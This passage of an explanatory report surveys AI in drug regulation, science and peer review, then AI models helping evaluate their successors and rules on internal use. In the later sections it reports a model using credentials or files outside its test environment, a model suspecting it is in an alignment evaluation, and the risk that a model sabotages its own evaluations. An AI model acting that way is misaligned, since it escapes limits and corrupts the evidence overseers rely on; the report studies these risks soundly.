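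Neither document allows a company to replace the control group with predictions, which would be much riskier. For example, patients with a disease might now lose eight points a year on a memory test, while a model trained on older trials predicts a loss of ten because care used to be worse. Patients on a useless drug would still lose eight points, so the drug would seem to have saved them two. Enrolling more patients would only make the false result look more certain. Randomisation prevents this error because the control patients receive care in the same clinics and at the same time as the patients on the drug.

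Companies can use health records to build control groups from patients outside a trial, but those patients may differ from the participants in ways the records don't show. Pressure to use these control groups may grow, especially for rare diseases with few patients. FDA officials have seen more submissions that combine AI with real-world evidence, which comes from sources such as health records, according to RAPS's *DIA*.

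### Joint principles that bind nobody

In January 2026, the FDA and the EMA issued ten joint principles, under which companies should define the context of use, match the amount of testing to the risk, document their data and keep monitoring models in use. Most of this is already in the FDA's draft, so the main news was that the two agencies agreed.

Like the draft guidance, the principles are not binding, and the FDA says developers "can consider" them. This matters less here because a company needs the regulator's approval and must prove that its drug works. The agency can decline to count an AI measurement it doesn't trust. Under New York's hiring law, by contrast, an employer can decide for itself that the rules don't apply and carry on hiring.

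### AI in the FDA's own reviews

The FDA's review is the last check before a drug goes on sale, but its reviewers now use AI too. In June 2025 the agency introduced Elsa, an assistant for its staff based on a language model. The agency said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write computer code. Staff were also using it to speed up reviews of trial plans and identify priorities for inspection. In November 2026 the FDA (2026) still listed its own use of AI as one of the main topics on its web page about the technology.

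In July 2025 CNN, citing current and former FDA employees, reported that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. Some employees said they had to spend extra time checking its answers and that it lacked access to many of the documents companies submit, which limited its use in reviews. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up. Marty Makary, then commissioner, said he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. A spokesperson for the health department said CNN had taken information out of context and that some of its sources had not used the tool's current version.

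Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the FDA does not seem to have published an error rate for Elsa. The agency's seven-step method wouldn't require one, because it is for companies and other outside parties. An invented study is fairly easy to catch, because a reviewer who looks for it won't find it. An omission is harder to spot, as with the benefits official's summaries. For example, a summary of 400 side-effect reports might leave out three cases of liver failure.

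The FDA has one strong protection against such omissions in trial results. Its statisticians usually receive individual patient data and can run their own analyses, so they don't depend on a summary from the company or Elsa. As long as this continues, Elsa should have little influence on whether the agency thinks a drug works.

AI could have more influence on where FDA staff look for problems. Pharmaceutical Online's *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities* reports that the agency has begun to use AI, particularly in its inspections. Inspectors can visit only some factories each year, so if software helps choose them, a badly run factory that it ranks as low priority may go unvisited. The FDA could measure how often this happens by also inspecting a few low-priority factories at random.

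## AI tools and the questions that science asks

Scientists choose what to study one project at a time, based on curiosity, money, equipment and what they can hope to publish. No agency approves their questions the way the FDA approves drugs. AI tools change some of these factors by making certain projects much faster, and a few tools now suggest questions as well. Two large studies published in 2026 examined how this affects the range of research, and their findings seem to conflict.

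### AI use in 41 million papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics to focus on papers that use AI rather than develop it.

The researchers trained a language model to recognise AI-assisted papers from their titles and abstracts. Experts then labelled a sample by hand, three to each paper. The experts almost always agreed with one another, and the model scored 0.875 against their labels, on a scale where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. It identified 310,957 AI-assisted papers, or 0.75% of the total.

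Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But according to Hao and colleagues, AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63% and reduces their engagement with one another by 22%.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a second language model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI-assisted papers at random, found their average position c, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

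extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the position of paper i. They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI-assisted papers.

"Engagement" here means citations between papers that cite the same earlier work. If 50 papers cite one original, they form 1,225 pairs, and one paper might cite the other in 100 of them. A 22% reduction would leave 78. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI papers attract "lonely crowds" of researchers who work on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

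### Reading the 4.63%

The figure compares two groups of papers, so it doesn't mean that science has lost 4.63% of its topics since AI arrived. More than 99% of the papers in the study did not use AI, and they largely determine the range of topics science covers. AI would narrow that range only if AI-assisted projects replaced more varied ones.

The measure also depends on the single farthest paper in each sample. This is a limited problem because Hao and colleagues also measured how evenly papers were spread across topics, and the AI-assisted papers were more clustered by that measure too. The extent of the AI-assisted papers was smaller in more than 70% of about 200 sub-fields.

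The right comparison is harder to identify. Papers that use electron microscopes would probably also cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't, since any method suits some questions better than others. Papers about skin cancer and asteroids may be closer together in the 768-dimensional space if both abstracts mention neural networks. A comparison with another widely used method would show how much of the gap is specific to AI.

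The engagement figure also has a fairly innocent explanation. Hao and colleagues found that the papers citing an AI-assisted paper cover a 3.46% wider range of topics than the papers citing other work. A cardiologist and a geologist may both find the same AI-assisted paper useful but have little reason to cite each other.

Selection affects the career results more seriously. Scientists count as AI users in the study if they have published an AI-assisted paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do that. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of involving AI, a scientist with 60 papers would have a 36% chance of counting as a user, and one with three papers a 2% chance. AI users would then look far more productive even if AI did not increase their output. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they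 can't fully establish cause and effect.

The same doubt applies to the narrowing of research topics. AI-assisted work is concentrated in areas with plentiful data, and Hao and colleagues found that data availability explained this concentration much better than a topic's popularity or funding priority did. But a geneticist may adopt AI because she already has a huge database. In that case, AI-assisted papers would cluster in data-rich areas even if nobody had changed subject.

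The study also covers mostly older tools. Its "generative AI" period begins in 2023, and its data end in March 2025. The most common methods in the sample include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in data that a researcher already has. A chatbot that proposes a hypothesis is a very different tool. The figures for the chatbot years look similar to the earlier ones, but Hao and colleagues treat them as preliminary, and the models have improved a great deal since.

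### What AlphaFold did to protein research

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied a single tool, AlphaFold, and had a much better way to isolate its effect. Working out the structure of one protein by experiment can take years and cost $100,000. In July 2021 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, made 365,000 of AlphaFold's predicted structures available for free, and a year later the total was more than 200 million.

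Hill and Stein used a curated database of about 547,000 proteins. Scientists had already solved the structures of roughly 8% of them by experiment, so the predictions added little there. For the rest, the predictions were new information. The researchers compared how the number of papers about each group changed between 2017 and 2024, leaving out papers that merely reported a structure. Suppose papers about solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100 while papers about unsolved ones rose from 1,000 to 1,320. The relative rise would be

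1.32 / 1.10 − 1 = 20%

Before 2021, research on the solved and unsolved proteins grew at about the same rate. Afterwards, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins. By 2024, the relative increase had reached 35% to 40%.

One example is the work of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. This led Pauli's team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join to recognise Bouncer, and experiments supported the idea.

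Before AlphaFold, the average solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average unsolved one, so a 40% increase still leaves the unsolved proteins far behind. AlphaFold may also not have caused the whole increase. If it raised the number of papers by 35% or more, over a quarter of the 2024 papers about these proteins would not exist without it, yet only about 2% of all protein papers that year cited AlphaFold. Hill and Stein suspect that many users don't cite it. Papers about unsolved proteins cited it about 50% more often than papers about solved ones, which supports their explanation. Sun, Choi and Yin, in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, use the same 2021 release to argue that AI can widen research.

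Early drug development has not followed. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein, and found no significant shift towards the unsolved proteins. The estimates are imprecise, and companies keep many such tests secret. But the result makes sense, because a chemist who knows a protein's shape still needs a reason to think that blocking it would help a patient. Insilico had plenty of data from patients' lungs when it chose TNIK. Biologists are only beginning to gather that kind of evidence for most of the newly predicted proteins.

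### How one tool can widen research while others narrow it

Most of the AI tools in the Hao study need data from their users. A hospital with 100,000 labelled scans can train a model this month, while a researcher with 40 patients can't, so the tool makes only the hospital's project easier. If scientists respond to that difference, they drift towards subjects that already have data.

AlphaFold helped researchers with the least information the most, reversing the advantage of those with more. DeepMind trained it on proteins whose structures scientists had already solved, but its predictions were about as reliable for unsolved ones, and anyone could download the predictions. A tool's effect on the range of research therefore depends a good deal on whether it needs scarce data or supplies it.

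The two studies also count different things. Hao and colleagues identify AI-assisted papers from their titles and abstracts. A biologist who starts from a structure predicted by AlphaFold and then spends two years on experiments may mention the tool only in the methods section, or not at all, and the study would then class her paper as done without AI. Hao and colleagues could therefore have counted some of the widening that Hill and Stein found as variety among papers without AI, which would make the AI-assisted papers look narrower by comparison.

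### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

AlphaFold gives scientists information but leaves them to choose the question. Co-Scientist, a system based on Google's Gemini language models, also proposes hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of "agents", each a language model with its own instructions.

A scientist writes down a research goal and any constraints. A generation agent then searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. A reflection agent first reviews these without searching the web and discards any that look flawed, unoriginal or otherwise unsuitable. It then reviews the rest more fully, using a literature search.

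The surviving hypotheses enter a tournament that uses Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Each starts with 1,200 points. A ranking agent takes two hypotheses, compares them, usually by simulating a scientific debate if they rank highly, and picks a winner, which gains points from the loser. Under the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis rated A should beat one rated B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

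so a hypothesis with 1,400 points should beat a newcomer with 1,200 about 76% of the time. If the newcomer wins, it gains more points than it would for beating an equal.

Meanwhile, an evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and the new versions compete in the tournament alongside the originals. Another agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the instructions of all the others. At the end, the scientist sees a ranked list of hypotheses and a written overview of promising directions.

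Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) says the system can explore thousands of research directions, but in a study of leukaemia drugs, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours reviewing the results. Scientists can steer the system as it runs and enter their own ideas in the tournament that ranks hypotheses, but nobody is likely to read the ones ranked near the bottom.

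The rating only measures how a hypothesis fares in matches that language models judge. Gottweis and colleagues tested the reflection agent on difficult science questions with known answers. The result implies that the agent would score a right answer above a wrong one about 65% of the time. If the debates were no more reliable, a correct hypothesis would lose its first two about 12% of the time. Those losses would make it less likely to be picked for later matches, because the system gives priority to new and highly ranked hypotheses. The tests used Gemini 2.0 models, and current models are far better at such questions.

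Human experts slightly preferred Co-Scientist's output to that of three other AI systems. Across 11 research goals, they gave it the best average rank, 2.36, while random ranking would have given each system an average of 2.5.

### Results in the laboratory

Experiments are a better test than ratings. Gottweis and colleagues report these results:

| Task | What scientists tested | What worked |
|---|---|---|
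| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia | 5 drugs, chosen by experts from the 30 top-ranked | 3 slowed the growth of leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia | 3 top candidates | 1 did so |
| Drug combinations for this leukaemia | 7 combinations | 2 worked better together than expected in both cell lines |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | 3 targets, with drugs that act on them | 2 reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |

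This is a good yield for a few hours of an expert's time, but killing cells in a dish is an early test of a drug. The one successful drug in the second row, KIRA6, acted on one type of leukaemia cell at about an eighteenth of the dose that affected the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison. Two of the other three types needed higher doses than the comparison cells, so the drug might do more harm than good in a patient with either of those types. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of AI in laboratories, also points out that human experts guided the work and decided which experiments to run first.

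Nobody tested the drugs further down the list, so there is little evidence about whether the ranking missed drugs that work. Testing five drugs from the top of the list and five from the middle, without telling the testers which were which, would give some idea of whether the tournament helps pick better drugs.

A fifth task came closer to such a test because scientists already had the answer. A group at Imperial College London had discovered, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. In two days, Co-Scientist produced a list of hypotheses with the same explanation at the top. The system had therefore kept a true hypothesis through every round. But this was only one question, and the people who wrote it already knew the answer.

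Nature published the work on Co-Scientist in May 2026, together with a paper on Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Nature Asia describes both as tools to assist researchers, not replace them. Google has since begun to offer Co-Scientist to individual researchers, and the US National Laboratories and the drug company Daiichi Sankyo have had early access to a business version. *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (Le Fil IA, August 2026) reports that Co-Scientist can now also plan experiments, run laboratory equipment and draft papers, and that it has produced experimentally confirmed results, including in the synthesis of new materials.

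The successes so far are separate cases. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the path from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal". Co-Scientist will repeat its ranking mistakes unless it receives experimental results. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on open-access papers and has access to few negative results, since scientists seldom publish them. It may therefore recommend an idea that laboratories have already tried without success.

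They also mention a risk of "homogenizing research directions". Switching to a rival's model may not help much. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Song and colleagues (2025) that the errors of leading models from four providers had correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. Co-Scientist has some protection against this risk, because one agent groups similar hypotheses so that scientists can see a wider range, and laboratories can supply their own unpublished data. It will only become clear whether this is enough when many laboratories use Co-Scientist on the same problems.

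### Why there is no decision to regulate

Suppose 200 laboratories study the same disease, and over five years 150 of them switch to studying the proteins with the most data because AI tools work best on them. Each switch may be sensible. A neglected protein might have led to a better treatment, but no laboratory decided that science should neglect it, so a regulator would have no such decision to review.

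An AI tool's ranking of hypotheses can influence a biologist as much as a credit score influences a bank. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't help here, though, because no applicant is refused when a hypothesis is ranked 400th. The EU's AI Act also excludes tools built only for research.

Requiring a human to approve the final choice would change very little, because scientists already make that choice. Google's announcement also says that users are responsible for any decisions they make with Co-Scientist's output. That is a reasonable way to assign blame for a bad experiment, but it can't make anyone responsible when a good experiment is never run.

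Funders make decisions that somebody could review, and AI has begun to play a part in these too. But funders see only the proposals that scientists submit. If AI has already steered most applicants towards the same few subjects, even a fair panel will fund a narrow range of work.

### The case for leaving it to scientists and funders

Many scientists would welcome the lack of a legal rule. Nobody knows in advance which questions will prove fruitful, and a regulator would know less than the people in the field. A rule about how widely research should range would also need an official to decide which topics are neglected, which would put more power over science in one place than any ranking tool has. Scientists also disagree with each other and win reputations by finding what others have missed.

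The evidence of harm is also too weak to justify restricting research. The 4.63% gap is small and might reflect where data already existed. The clearest causal study found that an AI tool widened basic research. Hao and colleagues accept that concentrated attention can help scientists replicate results and turn them into practical solutions.

However, leaving the choice to individual scientists doesn't remove the incentive to pick subjects that have the data AI needs. A young researcher who believes that AI will bring her more citations and an earlier promotion has good reason to choose a subject where it works, and she suffers almost none of the harm if everyone else does the same. Castellacci and colleagues describe this as a collective harm that no single researcher can observe. At a workshop in April 2026, academics debated the joint claim that the benefits of generative AI in research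 outweigh its risks and that self-regulation is enough to manage those risks. They voted ten to six in favour before the debate and nine to eight in favour afterwards. The group was small and unrepresentative, but those who changed their minds still accepted the benefits and doubted only that self-regulation was enough.

Funders can change the incentive without restricting what scientists study. In its summary of the Hao study, the University of Chicago, where one of the study's authors works, suggests that policy should reward research in areas with little data. For instance, paying for tissue samples from patients with a neglected disease would make AI more useful for studying it.

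AlphaFold owes much to a rule scientists made for themselves. Since the 1990s, researchers who want to publish a new protein structure have had to deposit it in a public database, and DeepMind trained its model on those deposits. Rules on disclosing AI use have worked much less well. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose help from a language model, and that readers think less of manuscripts that do. A journal can easily check that a structure is in the database before publishing a paper, but it has no comparable way to find out whether an AI system suggested the research question.

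## AI systems that carry out research, including research on AI safety

Co-Scientist mostly proposes ideas for people to test, but some systems also run the experiments and write up the results. An early example is a robot called Adam, which studied yeast genes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam as the first machine to make scientific discoveries by forming hypotheses and testing them in a laboratory. Research on AI itself is easier to automate because the experiments usually run entirely on a computer.

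### From a topic to a finished paper

The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built with university researchers, turns a broad topic into a complete paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes four phases. First, language models propose ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and the system discards any that closely resemble published work. Second, it writes and runs the code for the experiments, trying several versions in parallel. At the end of each stage of experiments, a language model picks the most promising version to continue from. Third, the system writes the paper, including charts and citations. Fourth, an automated reviewer scores the paper as a conference referee would.

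In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences on machine learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of ten, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it.

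The workshop was much less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%, and the team judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any accepted paper, so the organisers never gave the successful one a final review. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could still have rejected it.

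People also contributed more to the result than the phrase "fully AI-generated" suggests. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the project's technical report, the system produced about forty ideas and the researchers picked three. They ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best paper from each. Nobody edited the text or the code, so the description is accurate. But the experiment tested whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper when people chose among its outputs, and does not show how often the system succeeds.

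### What the workshop reviewers did not find

The successful paper tested a training technique meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar elements, and reported that it did not help. The reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result. They asked for a better reason to expect the technique to work, and for tests on more than one type of network and on tasks other than artificial arithmetic problems.

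The developers then examined the code and found an overlap of about 57% between the data used to train the networks and the data used to test them. A network can answer a question from memory if the question was in its training data. If a network has memorised 570 of 1,000 test questions, and a new technique raises its success on the other 430 from 50% to 60%, its overall score rises only from 78.5% to 82.8%. A real improvement of ten points then looks like one of about four. The experiment showed no benefit, but the overlap could have hidden one.

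The technical report's summary of the reviewers' criticisms does not mention the overlap, which the reviewers could hardly have found by reading a four-page paper. The developers also found a chart that contradicted the text, and a citation that credited a well-known type of network to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors. These are all errors in what was included, and a later check can catch them, but somebody had to read the code to find the overlap, the most serious of the three.

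The AI Scientist used models from 2025 and earlier. Lu and colleagues found that its papers improved as the underlying models did, so a similar system built on today's models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Reviewers might also find the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

### An automated reviewer with the opposite faults

Lu and colleagues compared their automated reviewer's verdicts with ICLR's decisions on papers from 2025. For human reviewers, they used a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which two committees independently judged the same papers. The automated and human reviewers both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66%.

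The equal scores conceal very different mistakes. The table applies the published error rates to 1,000 invented submissions, 300 of which the conference accepts.

| | Automated reviewer | Second human committee |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, out of the 300 accepted papers | 249 | 144 |
| Wrongly drops | 51 | 156 |
| Passes, out of the 700 rejected papers | 364 | 119 |

The automated reviewer loses a third as many accepted papers but lets through three times as many rejected ones. As a first screen, with people reading everything it passes, that is a fairly good pattern because the people can still remove the weak papers. As a replacement for the people, it would fill the conference with papers that a committee had turned down. (A conference's decision is itself a rough measure of quality, as the disagreement between the two human committees shows.)

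### Peer review with too many papers

Peer review is the main later check on research that a machine has helped to produce, and conferences are struggling to supply enough of it. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000, about double the year before, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

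ICLR has grown fastest. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 submissions for its 2026 conference, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. The computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) put the number of submissions for 2027 at 60,000. At four reviews per paper, the same reviewers would have to write about 13 each.

AI is only part of the reason for the growth. In explaining its rules for 2027, ICLR says that much of the growth came before AI tools could do much research, but that people can now use AI to generate "paper-shaped objects" whose main claims they can't understand or verify.

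Some papers are submitted with results that nobody has measured. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) lists 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 that contain placeholders or figures described as provisional. One has five tables of "simulated placeholder results". Shah does not claim that AI wrote these papers or that anyone meant to deceive. A reviewer who reads the captions will notice these cases, but an invented number without such a caption looks the same as a measured one.

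Many reviewers use AI as well. The AI-detection company Pangram Labs classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, compared with 1% of the papers, according to daily.dev's summary of a story in Nature. Detectors make mistakes, especially with text that a person wrote and an AI polished, so these figures are estimates.

### A trial of AI rules for reviewers

Kim and colleagues ran a large randomised trial at ICML 2026 to test whether rules on AI use change the outcome of peer review. One policy banned AI. The other let reviewers use it to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among papers whose authors had accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random 10% to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were almost identical.

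That is reassuring, but less than it seems, because many reviewers ignored the ban. Among reviews of papers moved to the ban, Pangram's detector classified only 59% as human-written, compared with 37% for the other papers. The two groups therefore differed in AI use by about 22 percentage points. If using AI in all of a paper's reviews changed its chance of acceptance by five points, the trial would have shown a difference of about one point, well within its margin of error. Two groups of reviewers can also accept the same share of papers but pick different ones, or miss different flaws.

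In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use. Many said they were short of time or unsure what was allowed. The survey was voluntary and left out people the organisers had caught, so the true rates may well be higher.

### What conferences and journals now require

Most of the new rules deal with disclosure and responsibility. For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2025) told authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for its output. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* is stricter, requiring that papers arguing a viewpoint be substantially written by people. Journal publishers often forbid reviewers to upload unpublished manuscripts to outside AI systems, though Frontiers now offers reviewers its own AI platform.

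Organisers enforce these rules where they can prove a violation. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) announced that ICML had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had broken the AI rules when reviewing other people's work. ICLR rejected papers that cited publications that don't exist. Its software raised many false alarms, so at least three people checked each flagged paper. Checking whether an experiment was sound takes far more work than checking whether a cited paper exists.

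ICLR has also begun to limit what reaches reviewers. For 2027 it allows 20 submissions per author, and only one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. In 2026 about a fifth of submissions had no author qualified to review. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, although the chairs call many of them excellent. The limit will save reviewers a lot of time, but a newcomer with two good papers can now submit only one, and reviewers won't see the other.

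AI can also help before review. ICLR offers authors feedback that reviewers never see, generated by a Google tool. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of responding ICML authors with experimental results ran new experiments because of the tool's comments. A good tool of this kind helps authors remove errors that overworked reviewers would miss.

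Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that undetected false findings can become training data for the next generation of models. Inside AI companies, one model affects the next more directly.

### When one model helps to test the next

AI companies use their models to write code, plan experiments, build tests and grade the results. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted. Much of this work is aimed at making models more capable, but some is used to decide whether a new model is safe to release.

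Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which describes the model's tests, reports that staff under time pressure used the model to debug the software for its own evaluations and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers don't want, could influence the infrastructure meant to measure it. It judged the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 to be very low. However, an ordinary mistake in the testing software could also distort the results.

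Such a mistake could reach a release decision. Suppose a company will release a model only if it behaves dangerously in fewer than 1% of test conversations. The company runs 2,000 conversations, and the model behaves dangerously in 30 of them, or 1.5%. An older model grades all 2,000 and flags 20. Staff read those 20 carefully, confirm 15 and dismiss five as false alarms. The safety report gives a rate of 0.75%, and an executive approves the release.

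People made the decision and checked every conversation the grader flagged, but the rate of dangerous conversations was twice what they thought, because another 15 were among the 1,980 that nobody read. The executive was in a similar position to the banks in the SCHUFA case, which relied on a score they had not calculated.

This omission is much easier to find than a discarded drug compound, because the company still has the conversations. If staff read a random 200 of the 1,980, they would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one that the grader missed. They could then read more, or replace the grader. A missing type of test is harder to notice. If an AI system drafted the list of dangers to test for and left one out, the company would have no conversations about it to sample.

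In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI describes giving six models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A model that keeps its first design for a safety test may not go on to write better ones, and a model that prefers its own work may grade a similar model leniently. Epoch did not study safety testing, so both concerns are inferences from related work.

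### The companies' case and the main doubt

The companies have a reasonable case for using AI here. Nobody could read every conversation in a large evaluation, and an AI grader that misses half of the dangerous ones still finds many more than a few employees reading a small sample. AI can also write far more tests than people would. Company staff review the evidence and outside evaluators test important models before release, so these tests are not the only check.

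Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used credentials or files from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5.

But a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic itself says that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. More accurate grading doesn't solve this, because the grader and the human reviewer both see only what the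 model did in the test. The suspicion weakens the evidence that the model would behave as well outside the test, though it doesn't show that the model would behave worse.

### Rules that reach use inside a company

Most of the rules discussed so far apply once a product goes on sale or affects people outside the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, goes further. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they review risks before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

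These companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This requirement can apply before a model has any customers, which is unusually early for a legal requirement. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not require a company to say which model graded its safety tests or how often people checked the grades, so a company could publish the 0.75% figure without those details and still comply fully.

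In the EU, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Companies that sign it must assess several severe risks, including loss of human control, and consider whether a model can automate AI research. They must also bring in independent evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

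The code's coverage of internal use is less certain than SB 53's. According to the AI Act's preamble, the duties for general-purpose models do not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company might keep one model for internal use and have it grade the safety tests of another model that it sells. A lawyer could argue that safety testing is essential to selling the second model, so the duties cover the first. The company could reply that the first model was not essential because the tests could have been graded in some other way.

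Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The wait gives staff time to find problems before the model influences its successor. The announcement concerns capabilities research, so it may not stop staff from using a new model in safety testing straight away.

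### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

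This could address the grading error directly. An outside evaluator who receives a finished model and a summary of the company's tests can't tell that 15 dangerous conversations went unflagged. Someone inside the company may be able to sample the conversations, ask who wrote the grader's instructions and compare the raw results with the safety report. Whether OpenAI's assessors can do this depends on the scope they have agreed with the company.

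Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. METR also works at OpenAI, so if it overlooks a kind of danger at one company, it may well overlook it at the other. OpenAI's choice of four organisations offers some protection against this if their scopes overlap enough for one to notice what another has missed.

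## Humanities grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

Outsiders rarely see what someone asked an AI system, how it answered and what decision followed. A lawsuit over cancelled research grants made all three public. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that Congress set up in 1965 to support work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy.

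The NEH normally chooses grants slowly. Expert panels and the agency's staff assess each application, a council that includes 26 private citizens makes a recommendation, and the chairperson decides. The agency almost never takes back a grant it has awarded. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about twenty years, could recall only a couple of terminations, which involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

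In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. He also created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body within the Executive Office of the President, to cut spending. Two of its staff, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) on 12 March. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what they did next.

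### One question about each grant

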